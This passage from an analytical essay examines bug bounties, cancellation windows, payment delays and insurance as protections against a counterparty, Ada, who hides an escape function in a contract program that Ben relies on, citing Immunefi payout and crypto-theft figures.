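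The rewards are small compared with what attackers can steal. Immunefi, which runs bounties for blockchain programs, has paid a median of $20,000 for a critical flaw and $10 million for the most valuable one. Immunefi's *What an Onchain Hack Actually Costs* puts the median theft in 2024 and 2025 at $2.2 million, or 110 times the median reward. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* reports that attackers took about $972 million in the first half of 2026, while Immunefi paid $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs. Even so, Immunefi counts about 1,238 critical flaws that researchers reported responsibly and about 320 that attackers exploited. The company has an interest in showing that bounties work, but the figures are some evidence that many people will accept much less than they could steal.

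Raising rewards has drawbacks. In *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*, samczsun argues that another audit is usually a better use of the money. If the reward rises with the amount a program holds, someone who finds a flaw may keep quiet until the program holds more.

Ada knows about her escape from the start, so she isn't in a race. If it works only for her, an outsider who finds it can't steal the money but could charge her for keeping quiet. She would pay up to 100 units to protect her deposit, so a bounty of 10 might not be enough to get the flaw reported. She is worse off if several people find it, because she has to pay them all.

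She could also have an accomplice claim the bounty. If Ben funds the bounty, she could plant a flaw just to collect it. If the bounty comes out of her forfeitable deposit, the accomplice could recover part of the deposit when she expects Ben to catch her. Therefore, only the part of the deposit that goes to Ben or another outsider should count towards the 6 units that deter her.

A bounty helps with flaws that a skilled stranger could find and demonstrate, including a tampered compiler if the compiled program is public. It won't reveal whether Ada knows the secret behind a hash condition or whether she plans to bribe the Recorder.

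### Cancellation windows

Reid and colleagues recommend cancellation periods for valuable agreements between organizations' AI agents, and a delay before transactions become final. They also suggest that a person approve anything irreversible. These measures give people time to notice a mistake, but they slow the agents down.

A cancellation window's protection depends on when it starts. If Ben can cancel within seven days of signing, he can use that time to review the code again. But an escape on day 29 will still work if that review misses it. Cancelling also won't help if he has already turned away his other suppliers.

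A delay that starts when money leaves the program is more useful. Suppose every payment waits five days in a separate account, and either party can object. If Ada withdraws her deposit on day 29, Ben can see the payment and ask an arbitrator to stop it, even if he never suspected the function existed. The delay has to be outside her program, or the escape could bypass it. It doesn't stop an escape that moves no money, such as a function that permanently blocks his claim.

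### Insurance

Insurance covers Ben's loss even if Ada has no money. If 2 percent of the programs that pass his inspection are decoys and each would cost him 100 units, a fair premium is 2 units plus the insurer's costs. He can then rely on a program he can't fully check, as long as the policy covers the way the program fails.

Hua and colleagues call their system insurance, but the payouts come from the provider's own deposit, so a provider that breaches loses money. Ordinary insurance moves the loss from Ben to the insurer, and Ada keeps her gain unless the insurer can recover the money from her. Insurance may even help Ada, because an insured Ben has less reason to inspect the code. An insurer could respond by requiring its own review and charging more for unusual programs.

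Insurance works best when decoys are unrelated. With 1,000 policies, the insurer in this example collects 2,000 units and expects to pay for 20 decoys. If all 1,000 programs came from the same tampered compiler, the insurer could owe 100,000 units. It would have to hold far more money than it collects in premiums, limit how many policies depend on one compiler or template, or exclude such failures and leave Ben to bear the losses.
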